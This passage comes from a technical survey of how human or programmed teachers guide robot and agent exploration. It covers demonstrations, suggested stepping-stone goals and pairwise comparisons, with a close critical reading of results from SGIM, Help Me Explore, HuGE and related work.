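In air hockey the robot had to hit the puck so that it struck a chosen point on the far edge of the table. The teacher was a program with 500 stored demonstrations, all aimed at one quarter of that edge. With the cost set to 100, SGIM-IM ended with about a tenth of the error of self-exploration and came close to SGIM-D at its best interval. These demonstrations improved the robot's aim along the whole edge, whereas in the fishing task a teacher who covered half the water could harm learning. This is probably because random movements rarely hit the puck, so any demonstration taught the robot something it needed for every target.

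The robot's requests for demonstrations became more frequent between about 1,500 and 4,000 movements, as its progress from practicing alone slowed, and then rarer once demonstrations no longer helped more than practice did.

In the fishing task, with the cost set to 2, SGIM-IM made an average of 52 requests in 5,000 movements, most of them early. The researchers compared it with SGIM-D at two fixed intervals, using recordings of the human teacher throughout. SGIM-IM had a lower error than SGIM-D with 61 demonstrations and a higher error than SGIM-D with 162. For the first difference, the paper reports "p < 0.5", which is probably a misprint for 0.05. As printed, the difference could easily be due to chance.

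The rule itself may matter less than these numbers suggest. In Nguyen and Oudeyer's *Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner*, an episode with a teacher takes five movements, including the demonstration, and an episode alone takes 15. At that rate, the 52 requests make up about 14% of episodes. But the robot asks at least one time in ten regardless of its progress, which by itself would produce about 36 requests. Measured progress and the even odds at the start account for the other 16 or so.

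The cost also doesn't measure a teacher's time or patience. The engineers set it to 100 in one task and 2 in the other. Someone who wanted the robot to respect a real person's limits would have to try several values to find the right one, or limit the number of requests directly.

### Deciding what to learn, how, and from whom

A robot in a home would meet several people, each good at different things. *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?* (Nguyen and Oudeyer) extends SGIM-IM so that the learner also chooses whom to ask. *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2012) goes further with SGIM-ACTS (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy), which chooses a goal, a way of learning and a teacher in a single decision.

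SGIM-ACTS records progress separately for every combination of region and strategy. With three teachers there are seven strategies: practising alone, mimicking each teacher, and emulating each teacher. The interest of a combination is its average recent progress divided by the strategy's cost, which was 2 for anything involving a teacher and 1 for practising alone. If emulating a teacher has recently brought progress of 0.10 in a region and practising alone has brought 0.06, the robot favours practising alone there, because the interest values are 0.05 and 0.06. SGIM-ACTS measures progress per movement, whereas SGIM-IM compared whole episodes of different lengths.

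The robot picks a combination at random 5% of the time so that it doesn't permanently abandon a teacher who was unhelpful early on. Otherwise it picks in proportion to interest, and in a quarter of all episodes it also aims close to the goal it has done worst on.

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated arm with one joint that could do two kinds of things with a ball. It could throw the ball to a given distance and height, or place it at a given angle, which requires bringing the arm almost to a stop there. Placing is harder because the robot controls the arm's acceleration. All three teachers were programs:

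- Teacher 1 could throw, having learned by self-exploration.
- Teacher 2 could place the ball at any angle, using an exact formula.
- Teacher 3 could place the ball just as well, but the learner misread two of the 14 numbers that describe each movement, taking them for their opposites.

The misreading simulates a difference between the teacher's body and the learner's. When the learner copies Teacher 3, its arm makes a different movement from the teacher's, but it still sees correctly where the ball ended up.

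Over 8,000 movements, SGIM-ACTS had a lower average error than random movements, self-exploration, or a fixed strategy of mimicking or emulating any one teacher. The robot emulated Teacher 3 about as often as Teacher 2, but rarely mimicked Teacher 3 because it found from its own record, without being told about the misreading, that this brought little progress. It rarely used Teacher 1 because it soon learned to throw by itself. Later in training, it spent more of its time on placing, and the share of practice it did alone rose steadily.

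Mimicry as a fixed strategy did badly even with a good teacher. The error hardly fell over the whole run, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of exploration. The learner picked up movements by copying, but it kept requesting demonstrations for goals in the same small part of the space.

The fishing robot also faced a mismatch, though a milder one. The human teacher moved an arm of the same build as the simulated one, so the only discrepancy came from approximating a continuous human movement with four positions per joint. Some approximations were poor, but this did little harm because the robot stored the landing points of its own copies, so even a bad copy was a correct example of where that movement leads. Storing the robot's own results partly answers the objection by Sigaud and colleagues that learning from demonstrations assumes a shared body. The robot still needs a way to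 translate the teacher's movement into its own, which would be much harder if a person demonstrated with their own arm and rod instead of guiding the robot's arm by hand.

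## Suggesting goals just beyond what the agent can do

A teacher who suggests a goal doesn't demonstrate a movement, so the robot doesn't have to translate one from the teacher's body to its own. The teacher can also suggest something the agent has never done, unlike a partner who only describes outcomes. But the agent then has to find its own way there, and in the kitchen experiment, having the phrases for the hard goals in advance gave it no visible benefit. Help Me Explore addresses this by first sending the agent to a goal it already knows that is one step from the new one.

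Akakzia and colleagues tried the method on GANGSTR, an agent that moves five blocks with a simulated arm. Like DECSTR, GANGSTR describes an arrangement by yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together and which are above others. There are three facts for each of the ten pairs of blocks, or 30 in all. The social partner was a program in every experiment in this section.

### How the protocol works

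The agent first moves at random until it has come across some easy arrangements. After that, every episode is either a solo episode, in which the agent picks the goal, or a social episode, in which the partner does. The experimenters set the percentage of social episodes beforehand. A social episode goes like this:

1. The partner looks through the arrangements the agent has reached so far and finds the stepping stones, those with at least one neighbour the agent has never reached. Two arrangements are neighbours if moving one block turns one into the other. The partner suggests a stepping stone.
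2. The agent tries to build it. If it fails, the partner suggests nothing more.
3. If it succeeds, the partner suggests an unknown neighbour, and the agent tries to build that from where it is, without clearing the table.
4. If this second attempt fails, the agent stores the pair of goals.

In a solo episode, the agent does one of two things with equal probability. It either rehearses, picking a stored pair at random and attempting the two goals in order as if the partner had suggested them again, or it draws a goal uniformly from the arrangements it has discovered. It learns from all of these attempts with hindsight relabelling.

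Suppose the agent can stack red on green on blue but has never made a taller tower, and the two other blocks are yellow and white. On the partner's map, the three-block tower has two neighbours that are one block higher. Every episode starts with all the blocks on the table, so the agent first builds the tower of three. The partner then suggests the same tower with yellow on top. The agent has probably never held a block above a tower of that height and may well knock it over. If it does, it stores the two towers as a pair. Some episodes later, alone, it draws the pair, rebuilds the tower of three and tries the yellow block again. Once the block stays up, the tower of four joins the repertoire and becomes a stepping stone to the tower of five next to it on the partner's map.

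The partner never shows the agent how to place the fourth block. The agent still has to discover that through random variation in its movements, but it now starts with a tower of three already built. If the blocks were scattered over the table, its random movements would have to build that tower first.

### Getting to the stepping stone

The protocol works only if the agent can get back to the stepping stone reliably, which may take several moves. GANGSTR therefore keeps a graph of the arrangements it has reached. Each link between two arrangements carries an estimate of the agent's success rate (SR) at getting from one to the other. To reach a distant goal, the agent plans a path through the graph and attempts the arrangements along it one by one, up to ten of them with 40 time steps each. The safest path is the one with the highest product of success rates:

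$$\text{path}^* = \arg\max_{\text{path}} \prod_{e\,\in\,\text{path}} \mathrm{SR}(e)$$

If a path has two moves with estimated success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, their product is 0.72. A detour of three moves at 0.95 each has a higher product, about 0.86, so the agent takes the detour. During training it alternates between the safest path and one of the five shortest, because it needs to try short paths to learn how reliable they are.

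These estimates change slowly. Each one starts at 0.5 and moves 1% of the way towards the latest outcome, so even 100 successes in a row only raise it to about 0.82. The graph can grow to more than 500,000 links, far too many for the agent to try each one that often. The agent therefore keeps only links that correspond to moving a single block, and it pools the outcomes of all links that differ only in which block has which role. Five blocks have 120 permutations, so an estimate can draw on up to 120 times as much evidence. The policy network has the same symmetry built in, so what the agent learns by putting yellow on one tower of four applies to all 120 such towers. The partner therefore needs to make far fewer suggestions than if the agent had to learn each tower separately.

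When the researchers removed the graph, so that the agent aimed straight at the final arrangement, its score with 0.2% social episodes fell by more than 45%. Without intermediate goals, the agent gets no reward until it completes a long sequence of moves, which it seldom does. Adding one intermediate goal, the arrangement just before the last, raised performance by 25%. Adding two brought the average back to the level of the full graph, though results varied more between runs.

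### How much help made a difference

The researchers varied the percentage of social episodes and scored each agent on the 264 test goals described earlier. The score is the average success rate over the 11 classes. They trained each version five times.

| Social episodes | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Fails to master the complex classes |
| 0.1% | Scores significantly higher than the agent alone and begins to learn complex classes |
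| 0.2% | Discovers every class and reaches the top score |
| 5% | Reaches a high score sooner than at 100% |
| 20% | Also faster than at 100%, and masters the complex classes quickly |
| 100% | Far better than the agent alone, but slower than at 5% or 20% |

Every agent that received help beat the solo agent by more than 30%. Agents helped 5% or 20% of the time did better than those helped 100% of the time, which Sigaud and colleagues liken to a finding in education that guided play works better than either free discovery or direct instruction. In this experiment, though, the advantage was in how fast the agents learned, and one block-stacking task is weak support for a comparison with children.

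The solo agent never built towers of four or five blocks. It discovered combined structures, such as two towers side by side, but never mastered them. In the runs with help, the agent began to build tall towers occasionally after the partner started suggesting them, and its success rate rose later. The agent built combined structures occasionally before the partner suggested any, but its success rate on them rose only after the suggestions started.

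Akakzia and colleagues conclude that the partner also makes goals easier to reach by pointing out a convenient stepping stone. This seems right, but the suggestions probably also gave the agent more practice on the combined structures. In a social episode, the partner always suggests a stepping stone the agent has already reached, then an arrangement it has never reached. In a class the agent had already discovered, that second goal must have been a colour combination it had not yet reached, and practice on it would have carried over to the others. Rehearsal also made the agent attempt these arrangements more often. The experiment does not separate the effect of the stepping stone from that of the extra practice.

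The researchers' claim that 0.2% is enough to master "all possible semantic configurations" goes beyond what they measured. Each of the 11 test classes contains 10 to 120 arrangements, so together they contain at most 1,320, less than 2% of the roughly 70,000 the arm can reach.

### What the 0.2% counts

The partner takes part in only 0.2% of episodes, but the agent also practises the partner's suggestions alone. Up to half of the solo episodes can go to this rehearsal, so the human share of practice can reach 0.2% + 99.8%/2, or about 50%. The actual share is lower whenever the agent has no stored pairs. It should also fall over time, since Sigaud and colleagues describe the agent as rehearsing a pair only until it masters it sufficiently. In addition, one goal in each pair was already in the agent's repertoire.

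When 0.2% of episodes were social, agents that rehearsed the suggestions they had failed reached the top score, while agents that forgot them struggled. At 20%, agents without rehearsal also reached the top score, but more slowly. So the partner can either help often, or help rarely and rely on the agent to keep practising. The researchers didn't test rates in between, so how little help an agent can succeed with without rehearsal is unknown.

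Rehearsal also reduced the partner's work. With 20% social episodes, the rehearsing agent got through the stepping stones faster, and after about 30% of the training the partner had nothing left to suggest. The agent practised alone from then on, so social episodes made up about 6% of the whole run.

*Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents* (Akakzia, 2022), a doctoral thesis that also develops a later version of the method, reports a test with no rehearsal. The agent is a point that moves through four simulated mazes, and the partner suggests the centres of cells. In one maze, the agent never left the first room without help, but it reached the rooms beyond when 1% of its episodes were social. With 10%, it mastered every cell of the two mazes called Corridor and Four Rooms, and 100% brought no further improvement. In the hardest maze, the agent discovered about as many cells with 1% as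 with 10% or 100%, but it couldn't reach all of them reliably, because that took more practice than the few suggestions provided.

The partner also needs knowledge that is easy to overlook. In the blocks experiment, it had a map of the whole goal space and an up-to-date list of every arrangement the agent had reached. The researchers generated the map with a program that moves one block at a time on a three-dimensional grid. A person who suggests goals in 0.2% of the episodes would still need to know what happened in the rest to pick a stepping stone.

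The partner doesn't aim for any particular arrangement either. It suggests arrangements just beyond the agent's list, and the score measures how widely the agent's abilities spread by rewarding success across many classes. The 0.2% is therefore little help in estimating how much teaching a robot would need to build one kind of tower and choose to build it when left alone.

### Letting the agent ask

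In the thesis, the agent itself decides when to have a social episode. A neural network predicts its success rate on each goal it has discovered, and the agent compares the current prediction with an earlier one. The size of the change is its learning progress on that goal. The probability of asking the partner for help is

$$p_{\text{ask}} = e^{-\beta \,\cdot\, \overline{LP}}$$

where $\overline{LP}$ is the average learning progress over all discovered goals, and $\beta$ is a number the experimenters choose. With $\beta = 50$ and an average progress of 0.10, the agent asks in fewer than 1% of episodes. If progress drops to 0.02, it asks in about 37%, and if progress stops completely, it always asks. A higher $\beta$ makes it wait for progress to fall further.

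The fishing robot in the previous section compared its progress with a teacher to its progress alone. This rule instead uses a single average over everything the agent has learned and doesn't account for whether the partner's help was useful. An agent with a useless partner would make less progress and so ask for help more often.

Akakzia points out that the average becomes unreliable as the list of goals grows, and expects an agent that has mastered most of its goals to ask too rarely, but the formula implies the opposite. A mastered goal shows no progress, so it lowers the average and makes the agent more likely to ask, even while it is still improving on a few difficult goals. The thesis suggests also considering how many new goals the agent is discovering, so that it doesn't ask while its exploration is going well.

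The experiment again used five blocks and added a fact about whether each block is on the table. It had 10 test classes of 20 goals each and five runs per agent. The partner's map was much smaller than before, with 321 arrangements: all the blocks spread out on the table, and every possible tower of two to five blocks. To measure how widely the agents explored, the experiment used a separate map of 12,666 arrangements, including those 321.

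| Agent | Social episodes | Success rate | Partner's map covered | Wider map covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the partner | 100% | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 22% | 36% |
| Asks, β = 20 | 51.6% | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 99% | 21% |
| Asks, β = 50 | 7.0% | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 97% | 20% |
| Asks, β = 100 | 0.5% | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 66% | 19% |
| Asks, β = 200 | 0.001% | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 10% | 18% |
| Never asks | 0% | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 10% | 14% |

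When 0.5% of episodes were social, the agent did clearly better than it did alone, but it found only two thirds of the partner's towers. It needed about 7% to find nearly all of them. The training curves run to roughly 250,000 episodes, so 0.5% would be about 1,250 social episodes, with one or two suggestions each. A person who took ten seconds per suggestion would need between three and a half and seven hours to make them.

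The always-guided agent had a lower success rate than agents with about 7% or 52% social episodes, although its partner led it to more of the wider space than any other partner did. This is not clear evidence for moderate help, because the content of the help changed along with the amount. The always-guided agent's partner used the map of 12,666 arrangements, since Akakzia found that an agent with no solo episodes needed the larger map.

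The agents also discovered arrangements the partner never suggested. With $\beta = 20$, the agent reached about 890 more arrangements on the wider map than the agent that never asked, and at most 290 or so of these were on the partner's map. Building towers probably produced other structures along the way, which the agent could then practise as its own goals.

The timing of requests for help seems to matter little. Akakzia compared the agent with $\beta = 50$, which asked based on its progress, to three agents that asked at a fixed rate and had 6.5%, 7.8% and 9.5% social episodes. The fixed-rate agents had success rates of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.91, against 0.93 for the progress-based agent, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The progress-based agent reached unknown goals slightly more often after reaching a stepping stone. It also built towers of five 106 times,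 while the two fixed-rate agents with a similar amount of help did so 71 and 87 times, and the one with the most help 138 times. Akakzia takes these results as evidence for asking on the basis of progress. They fit that view, but the advantage is small and the spread is wide (106 ± 33).

The table suggests a possible reason. An average progress of about 0.053 would produce both observed shares of social episodes, 7% at $\beta = 50$ and 0.5% at $\beta = 100$. If the agents' progress stayed close to that value for most of the run, they asked for help at a nearly constant rate, and a fixed rate would work just as well. This would also explain why doubling $\beta$ from 100 to 200 reduced the partner's help to almost nothing.

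### What the agent should rehearse

The thesis also compares ways to rehearse, all with $\beta = 50$ and between 7% and 9% social episodes:

| What the agent does with a failed suggestion | Discovered goals | Times the partner suggested an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the unknown goal and picks its own stepping stone | 5,833 | 1,878 |
| Stores the pair and repeats both | 4,306 | 1,280 |
| Stores the unknown goal and aims straight at it | 4,298 | 1,113 |
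| Mixes the unknown goal with its own goals | 4,403 | 951 |
| Forgets it | 4,177 | 6,478 |

The agent that chose its own intermediate goals did best. Repeating the partner's route helped for roughly the first 120,000 episodes. After that, an agent that aimed straight at the unknown goal did as well as one that repeated the route, probably because the agents had learned enough by then to find their own routes.

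The agent that mixed suggestions in with its own goals improved much more slowly than those that kept them separate. This makes sense, because an agent that draws uniformly from some 4,400 goals will pick one of the partner's 321 arrangements at most about 7% of the time, and one it has yet to reach even less often. Keeping suggestions in a separate store guarantees that the agent practices them regularly.

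The forgetful agent had the lowest success rate, and the partner suggested unknown goals to it about five times as often as to the agent that repeated pairs, probably because goals the agent failed to reach stayed unknown and the partner kept suggesting them.

### Could the agent find the stepping stones itself?

The partner would be unnecessary if a sampler could find stepping stones. Akakzia and colleagues compared the agent with 0.2% help to two automatic curricula. One was the learning-progress sampler described earlier, which chose among the 11 test classes and still couldn't cover the whole space. The other trained three networks to estimate how well the agent would do on a goal and favoured goals on which their estimates disagreed, but it did no better than uniform sampling.

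*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes the reliance on ready-made classes as a general weakness of samplers based on learning progress, which need either a great many attempts or brittle groupings defined by experts. The thesis had already tried a sampler without such classes. It used a network to estimate progress on individual goals and chose among the 50 with the most progress, but that agent also got stuck.

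Better estimates of learning progress might not have helped, because learning progress is high for goals the agent is currently improving on, while the useful stepping stone is often a goal it mastered long ago. An agent that always succeeds at building a tower of three can make no more progress on that goal, so a sampler that follows learning progress moves on to others. But the agent needs to start from a tower of three to find a tower of four.

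The thesis tested this idea more directly with agents that went to a known goal and then acted at random from there. One picked the goal uniformly, another from arrangements it had rarely visited, and a third from goals with high learning progress. All three found a few towers of three but not the more complex arrangements. The agents chose where to start exploring without knowing which new arrangements were nearby, and random movements only occasionally lead to something new, even from a good starting point.

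Other automatic methods may be stronger than these. In *Planning Goals for Exploration*, Hu et al. (2023) had the agent learn a model of its surroundings and use it to plan which goals would be the best starting points for exploration. A simulated robot arm learned to build a tower of three blocks on command. That is shorter than the towers of four and five that GANGSTR needed help with, but the two environments differ, and neither the Help Me Explore paper nor the thesis includes Hu et al.'s method among its baselines. The experiments show that a partner with a map beats several common samplers, but they leave open whether a better explorer could do without a partner.

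### Goals chosen without regard to the agent

A partner who doesn't know what the agent can do could still suggest goals from anywhere in the space. The thesis tests this with agents that receive some of their goals from the simulator, which draws valid goals at random whether or not the agent is ready for them. There is no stepping stone and no choice about when to ask. In a task where a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a target position, the success rate on the simulator's goals rose steadily with the share of outside goals:

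| Outside goals | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agents that relied on their own discoveries mostly pushed the object around at table height, because that's where it usually ended up. Goals in the air led the others to lift it. The agent needed a large share of outside goals to do well in this experiment, whereas an agent with a good partner needed at most a few percent in the five-block task. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and agents differ and the agents in this experiment didn't rehearse outside goals separately. Still, it suggests that choosing outside goals well can make up for having few of them.

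Outside goals made no significant difference when a simulated hand had to turn an egg-shaped object, probably because almost any finger movement turns it, so an agent acting at random already finds many positions. When the task was only to move the fingers to given positions, outside goals reduced the variety of goals the agent discovered. Yet the agent without outside goals had the lowest success rate on the positions the researchers tested, because its wide exploration had taken it to other positions.

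### Putting a person in the partner's place

A real person would struggle to suggest arrangements the way the partner in the thesis does, by specifying all 35 facts about the five blocks, including those that follow from the others. As future work, Akakzia proposes letting people give only the few facts they care about, or say something like "build a pyramid" and leave the agent to choose which blocks to use. DECSTR's language generator could turn such an instruction into a set of matching arrangements. The partner would then pick the next goal based on which arrangement the agent had built.

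The later partner's map may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because its 321 arrangements amount to one rule a child could apply, which is to put another block on the tower. A person watching the robot could follow that rule without memorising anything, as long as they could see how tall a tower the robot can already build. They couldn't easily reproduce the complete record of which colour combinations the agent has made, but they might not need it if the agent treats the blocks as interchangeable.

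Sigaud and colleagues raise another problem, that the agent always drops its own plans to pursue whatever goal its partner suggests. The later version can choose when to ask for a suggestion, but not whether to accept it. They propose giving agents a way to weigh a suggestion against their own goals, so that some agents, like some children, would be more teachable than others. Such an agent might turn down good suggestions as well as bad ones, so a person would need more than 0.2% of its episodes to get the same result.

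## Steering exploration by comparing states the agent has reached

A partner who suggests stepping stones has to know which unreached goals lie next to the ones the agent can already reach. Judging which of two states the agent has reached is closer to the desired goal takes much less knowledge. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) uses these judgments to decide where the agent explores next. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* with programs as teachers, with more than a hundred volunteers, and on a physical robot arm.

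### How HuGE works

One round of learning goes like this:

1. The agent draws a target from a set that the experimenters have fixed, such as positions in the far room of a maze.
2. From all the states it has ever reached, it picks one that looks promising for that target.
3. It uses its goal-conditioned policy to go there. When it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time, it acts at random for a fixed number of steps.
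4. It stores the attempt and trains the policy with hindsight relabelling.
5. Every so often, a person sees pairs of states the agent has reached and says which of the two is closer to the target. The agent uses the answers to improve its choices in step 2.

Akakzia's agents also returned to a known goal and acted at random from there, but they had no information about which starting points led anywhere useful. HuGE gets that information from the comparisons.

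A neural network turns the answers into an estimated distance $f(s, g)$ between a state $s$ and a target $g$, where a smaller number means closer. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives the probability that a person will call $s_1$ closer to the target than $s_2$:

$$P(s_1 \text{ closer than } s_2 \mid g) = \frac{e^{-f(s_1, g)}}{e^{-f(s_1, g)} + e^{-f(s_2, g)}}$$

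Training adjusts $f$ to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The agent then picks the state $s$ to return to with probability

$$p(s \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(s, g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha f(s', g)}}$$

where the sum runs over all the states it has reached, and $\alpha$ sets how far it trusts the estimate.

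The paper describes $f$ as a distance, and its sampling rule has a minus sign to match. But its printed likelihood has no minus signs, so the state that people call closer receives the *larger* $f$, as if $f$ were a score. An agent that followed both formulas literally would return most often to the states people had judged farthest away. The formulas above treat $f$ as a distance throughout.

Suppose the agent has reached two states, with $f = 1$ and $f = 2$. It returns to the nearer one with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^{-2})$, or 73%, at $\alpha = 1$ and 95% at $\alpha = 3$. At $\alpha = 0$ the probability is 50%, because the agent ignores the estimate. The agent picks the nearest state less often when there are many distant ones. If one state has $f = 1$ and twenty have $f = 2$, it picks the nearest only 12% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 50% of the time at $\alpha = 3$.

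### Why wrong answers do limited damage

The usual way to learn from comparisons is to fit a reward function to the answers and train the policy to maximise it, so the policy also learns any mistakes in the answers. *SENIOR* (2025) still does this, but also uses people's preferences to direct exploration.

In HuGE, the answers only affect which state the agent returns to. The policy learns by imitating the agent's own past actions with hindsight relabelling, and people's judgements of an outcome don't change which actions led to it.

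Torne and colleagues conclude that if feedback is wrong or absent, exploration suffers but the policy still converges to the optimal solution. This is roughly right for states the agent has visited, but for the target it depends on the agent getting there at least once, because states it never visits don't appear in its training examples. The policy might still reach such a state by generalising from nearby ones, but this was unreliable in the experiments. In a large maze, an agent that used the same learning method without returning to promising states ended up 29.6 units from the target, about as far away as one that had learned nothing.

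The relabelled examples aren't necessarily optimal, because each shows one way to reach a state, which may not be the shortest. The researchers found that if the agent lingers in one place, the repeated steps fill the training data and the policy tends to get stuck there, so HuGE ends an attempt early when the agent stops making progress. The quality of the exploration therefore affects the policy, even though human judgments don't enter its training directly.

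The researchers tested weakened feedback in a simulated building with four rooms, where a program gave the answers:

- They added random noise to the distances the program compared. The agent started about 1.6 units from the target, and noise of size 1 produced an estimate with three separate peaks, only one of them at the target. The agent explored around all three and still learned to reach the target, though it took longer.
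- They had the program answer only when one state was clearly closer than the other. With a threshold of about one room's width, the agent again succeeded more slowly.
- They stopped updating the estimate once the agent entered a particular room. The earlier they stopped, the longer the agent took, but it succeeded even then. They attribute this partly to random exploration and partly to a small chance of picking the final target as the state to head for.

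These tests cover feedback that is noisy, coarse or missing. None used answers that were consistently wrong in the same direction, which people can easily give. In the four-room building, the agent starts in the bottom right room and the target is in the top right room, but the only route is through the two rooms on the left. Someone who judged by straight-line distance would keep calling the wall between start and target closer than the doorway that leads to the target. If the wall had $f = 1$ and the doorway had $f = 2$, the agent would choose the doorway only 5% of the time at $\alpha = 3$. It could still get through eventually, since no state it has reached ever has zero probability, but this might take far too long to be practical for training a robot.

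### Results with simulated teachers

The main comparison used six simulated tasks. A program answered the questions using a distance formula the researchers wrote for each task. In the kitchen task, which is unrelated to the text-based kitchen in earlier sections, a robot arm must open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order. The table gives the average final distance to the target over four runs. Each task has its own units, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

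| Task | HuGE | Hindsight relabelling alone | Reward learned from comparisons | Distance formula used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 1.15 ± 0.67 | 0.48 ± 0.39 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Large maze | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 29.6 ± 2.2 | 18.5 ± 5.6 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.00 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 ± 0.21 | 11.72 ± 0.11 | 3.43 ± 4.37 | 2.84 ± 2.72 |
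| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.1 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 0.1 | 6.6 ± 0.0 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 ± 0.73 | 12.87 ± 0.01 | 12.54 ± 0.01 | 12.75 ± 0.01 |

The last column matters most, because that agent received as its reward the same formula that the program used to answer HuGE's questions. It did as well as HuGE in the two mazes, so comparisons had no advantage there over a decent hand-written reward. In the block tasks it made no progress, while HuGE succeeded with less information from the same formula. This supports the researchers' view that the advantage comes from using the formula only to direct exploration. However, they did not tune the formulas, and a patient engineer could probably write a better reward for stacking blocks.

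An agent that explored rarely visited states without guidance got within 0.13 ± 0.18 units in the four rooms. It would presumably have done worse in the larger tasks, but the researchers tested it only in the four rooms.

Learning a distance estimate also reduced the number of questions HuGE needed. In Dynamical Distance Learning, an older method, a person picks the most promising state and the agent heads for exactly that state until the next question. In the four rooms, HuGE needed 40% fewer answers than this method when the program answered every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when it answered every 500. At the longest interval, three of the older method's four runs failed. HuGE's estimate covers states nobody has compared, so the agent can keep making progress between rounds of questions.

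Five comparisons per session worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was clearly worse. More frequent sessions reduced the number of steps the agent needed but required more answers in total. A person would therefore do better to answer rarely when training a simulated agent and often when training a real robot, whose time is the bottleneck.

### Results with people

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 volunteers in 13 countries. Each volunteer saw two pictures of the kitchen and clicked on the one closer to completing the task, or on "I don't know". The researchers asked each volunteer for 30 answers, which took about two minutes, so the whole experiment took roughly three hours of human attention. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, training continued without an answer.

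The agent learned better from the volunteers than from the program. The researchers suggest that people's answers contain more information than the program's simple formula, which is plausible because a person looking at a picture can notice things the formula leaves out. The volunteers also did better than four annotators who gave 1,670 answers, so a mixed crowd does no obvious harm. The comparison can't show that variety helps, because the volunteers also gave 60% more answers. They were acquaintances of the research team, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree, so they may have been more careful than paid strangers.

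The robot experiments used far fewer answers, all from one annotator. A physical arm learned to pick up and place objects with about 130 comparisons over 20 or 30 hours of training (the paper gives both figures), and to draw the letter U with 150 comparisons over six hours. The drawing task had no formula for success, so two people scored the results from 0 to 10.

Both robots started from five imperfect demonstrations, which trained the policy and the distance estimate. Since a demonstration usually gets closer to the target as it goes on, HuGE treats every later state as closer than every earlier one. A drawing attempt lasts 12 steps, so a full-length demonstration yields 78 comparisons, and five yield 390. That is more than twice the annotator's 150 answers, so those answers don't measure what the robot would need to learn the task from scratch.

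### How much the agent decides for itself

People set the final target in all of these experiments. HuGE chooses intermediate goals and may take a route nobody had in mind, but it doesn't decide what to learn. It resembles an autotelic agent in step 2, where it picks its own goal for the episode from a repertoire of everything it has reached. However, people's answers have trained its goal sampler to guide it toward the target they set.

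This makes the human share of practice hard to apply as a measure. Nearly every goal is a state the agent discovered, so the share is close to zero if we count goals by where they came from, but close to 100% if we count them by what they are for. A person who teaches a robot to draw a U this way narrows its practice almost completely, even though the U is the only goal they give it.

### Judging what kind of thing to explore

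Human judgements can also steer an agent that has no final target. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020) presents IMGEP-HOLMES, a program that searches for varied patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life in which a grid of cells evolves according to local rules. The program sets the rules and the starting grid, runs the simulation and analyses the final image. Its goals are points in a space of image features that it learns during the search.

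A single set of features limited what the program found, because features that captured one kind of variety well led it to miss others. IMGEP-HOLMES therefore starts with one neural network that summarises all the pictures, then splits the pictures into two groups when that network stops improving and trains a new network for each group. After each split, the search pauses while the user scores the groups. The program then picks a group, and is more likely to pick one with a higher score, before choosing a random goal within that group's range of features.

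Over 5,000 simulations, the user stepped in 11 times and gave an average of six scores each time, about 66 in all. With this guidance, the program found more variety within the preferred kind of pattern than it did without it. The two kinds of pattern were compact, self-contained shapes that can move, and patterns such as stripes and spirals that spread over the whole grid.

The user was a program, though, that scored each group by counting how many of its pictures belonged to the preferred kind. A person would look at a few examples and might misjudge a mixed group. A human evaluator took part only in choosing how to measure variety.

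As in HuGE, the scores affect only where the search goes. The user decides which kind of variety is interesting, but the program sets every individual goal, so it has far more freedom than HuGE.

### Putting preferences into the reward

Most later work of this kind comes from skill discovery, a neighbouring field in which an agent learns a collection of distinct behaviours, called skills, without an outside reward. A single policy takes a code along with the current state, and the agent earns reward when different codes lead to recognisably different behaviour. The code plays much the same role as an autotelic agent's goal description, except that its meaning emerges during training. Without guidance, such agents often learn varied but useless skills, such as making a simulated cheetah roll in every direction.

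In *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023), a teacher compares short stretches of the agent's behaviour, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1 for each state. The agent learns varied skills only in states that score at least $\beta$. It also earns reward for visiting high-scoring states and states it has rarely seen, so the estimate of the preferred region becomes more accurate as the agent explores.

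The threshold $\beta$ sets how much the agent narrows its exploration. When the teacher preferred that a simulated cheetah run backwards, a low threshold produced skills that covered only short distances, and a high one produced skills that covered long distances but resembled each other. Speeds varied most at a threshold of 0.5. The teacher was a program in every experiment, and in the navigation task it preferred states near a fixed point in one corner. This preference is very close to a target, so the agent had less freedom than the lack of an explicit goal suggests.

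Restricting where skills end up doesn't control how the agent gets there. In a room with hazards, some of these skills reached safe places by crossing dangerous ones. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore reward the whole path:

$$r = \alpha \, r_{\text{preference}} + r_{\text{diversity}}$$

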